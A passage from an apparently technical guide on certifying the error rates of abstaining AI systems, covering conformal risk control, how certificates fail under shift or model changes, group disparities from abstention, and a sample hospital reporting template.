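The original method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. Generalized risk meets this condition, but selective risk doesn't, as the ten cases showed. The 2022 paper shows that without the condition the method can fail by an arbitrary amount.

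Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to selective risk. If α is the limit and n the number of marked cases, the accuracy of accepted answers is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1},$$

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when the evaluator removes one marked case. With 1,000 cases, a 5% limit and an average K of 2, the guarantee falls from 95% to 94.6%. K tends to be small if confidence ranks the answers reasonably well. The evaluator has to estimate it by resampling, however, so the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. The derivation also seems to require dividing the correction by the coverage, which would double it for a system that answers half its cases.

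### What an average error rate hides

A limit on the average error rate can let through very doubtful answers. Suppose a system's 900 most confident answers contain 9 errors, and the limit is 5%. A method that maximises coverage can accept another 144 answers that are wrong 30% of the time, because about 52 of the 1,044 answers are then wrong, which is 5%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, each of those extra answers loses 2 points on average. An operator who knows how much correct answers, errors and abstentions are worth should use those values to set the threshold, and use the certificate as a check.

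The average also counts all errors equally. If the hospital accepts 7,000 readings a month and has certified an error rate of at most 1%, up to 70 readings may be wrong. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed pneumonia, the total penalty for 70 errors could be anywhere from 350 to 7,000. The hospital can certify a separate limit for missed pneumonias. If it checks 3,000 accepted readings and finds none, the upper bound is 0.1% of accepted readings, or seven missed pneumonias a month.

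### How a certificate fails

The error rate among accepted answers can rise when the mix of questions changes, even if the system is no worse on any kind of question. Suppose 90% of accepted answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are to hard questions, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall error rate is 1%. If hard questions grow to 40% of accepted answers, the overall rate rises to 2.5%.

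*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested several certification rules for language models on data that differed from the data used to set the threshold. With a 10% limit on selective risk, the best rules that still answered a useful share of cases broke the limit in two or three of 27 tests. Thresholds can break the limit even when the confidence score ranks errors well. On one small Qwen model, two scores ranked errors almost equally well, but thresholds on one broke the limit three times as often as thresholds on the other. Certifying one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately altered data, then using the stricter one, led to the fewest failures. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs another test, but the precaution takes little extra work.

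The CIC guarantee assumes a fixed model with fixed sampling settings. A provider can replace a hosted model overnight, and the new version may give a confidence of 0.95 where the old one gave 0.80. Different answers then pass the threshold, and the certificate no longer applies. Changing the prompt has the same effect. Operators should keep the same model version where they can, and recertify whenever it changes.

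**Repeated use of the test set.** A 95% bound fails up to 5% of the time. If a developer tests 20 versions of a system, each with an error rate just over the limit and each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same cases makes the results less independent, but it also lets developers tune the system to those cases, even by accident. Li discloses that the trial-reading model was the second model tested on the same questions, and that three decisions about it drew on the first model's test results. An evaluator who plans five tests can give each a fifth of the allowed chance of failure. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% then takes about 460 accepted answers with no errors in each test, instead of 300.

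### Groups that abstention leaves behind

A system can meet its overall error limit while failing one group badly. Suppose 1,000 accepted answers contain 10 errors, for an error rate of 1%. If 50 of those answers concern one group of patients and include 5 of the errors, the error rate for that group is 10%.

Abstention often widens such differences. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell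 as the system abstained more.

The cause is usually a shortcut in the training data. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a *margin*, which is an answer's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. Confidence here has no upper limit. Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy in that group rises from 84% to 96%. In a group with a mean of −0.3 and the same standard deviation, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 38% to 29%.

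They also compared each system with a hypothetical one that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real systems did worse on the worst group. Training models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention largely fixed the problem, and abstention then helped every group. However, this training requires knowing each training case's group.

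These were image classifiers and small language models that are long outdated, but later work finds related problems. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small subgroups. The harm here may be lower coverage rather than more errors, so members of one group would wait for a human reviewer more often.

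*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measured differences in coverage between groups for models that match images with text. It proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. On photographs of birds against land or water, one common confidence score produced a larger gap than another for all three models tested, but on a second dataset neither score was consistently better. Equal coverage wouldn't make the groups equally accurate, so an evaluator has to report both coverage and accuracy for each group.

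One remedy is to certify each group separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a threshold for each group and subgroup, and divides the allowed chance of failure among them so that all the limits hold at once. With ten groups and a 1% limit, each group needs about 530 accepted answers with no errors, or 5,300 in total, compared with 300 to certify only the overall rate. A group that makes up 2% of accepted answers would reach 530 only after about 26,500 accepted answers overall, so the evaluator should sample small groups more heavily.

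### A reporting template

The example below uses an imaginary hospital with two kinds of X-ray scanner. The deferral rule gives a threshold of 0.92 for the example's prices, which include the cost of human review.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and data | Model version and prompt fixed; 2,000 new X-rays, used once |
| Prices | 100 for an average wrong reading, 5 for a review; reviewers are wrong on 3% of deferred cases |
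| Threshold | 0.92, set before the test |
| Coverage | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |
| Error rate among accepted readings | 14 of 1,400 (1.0%); 95% upper bound 1.6% |
| Confident errors per thousand cases | 7.0 (95% interval 3.8 to 11.7) |
| Most serious errors | 2 missed pneumonias; 95% upper bound 0.45% of accepted readings |
| Fixed scanners | Coverage 74%; 9 errors in 1,260 accepted readings (0.7%, upper bound 1.2%) |
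| Portable scanners | Coverage 47%; 5 errors in 140 accepted readings (3.6%, upper bound 7.4%) |
| One score suited to the use | Average cost of 3.1 per case, including reviews and reviewers' mistakes |

Average cost suits this hospital because its prices and threshold are fixed. A hospital that expects its reviewers' capacity to vary should instead show the risk–coverage curve over the likely range. A company selling to many hospitals needs a score that covers many thresholds.

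The rows for the two scanners show a difference that the overall figures don't. An accepted reading from a portable scanner is five times as likely to be wrong as one from a fixed scanner, and patients scanned with the portable one are often too ill to move. Sending all 140 accepted portable readings to a reviewer would cost about 1,120 in fees and reviewers' mistakes and would avoid only 500 in errors. Leaving the threshold alone is therefore cheaper at these prices, but the hospital has to decide whether that is fair to those patients.
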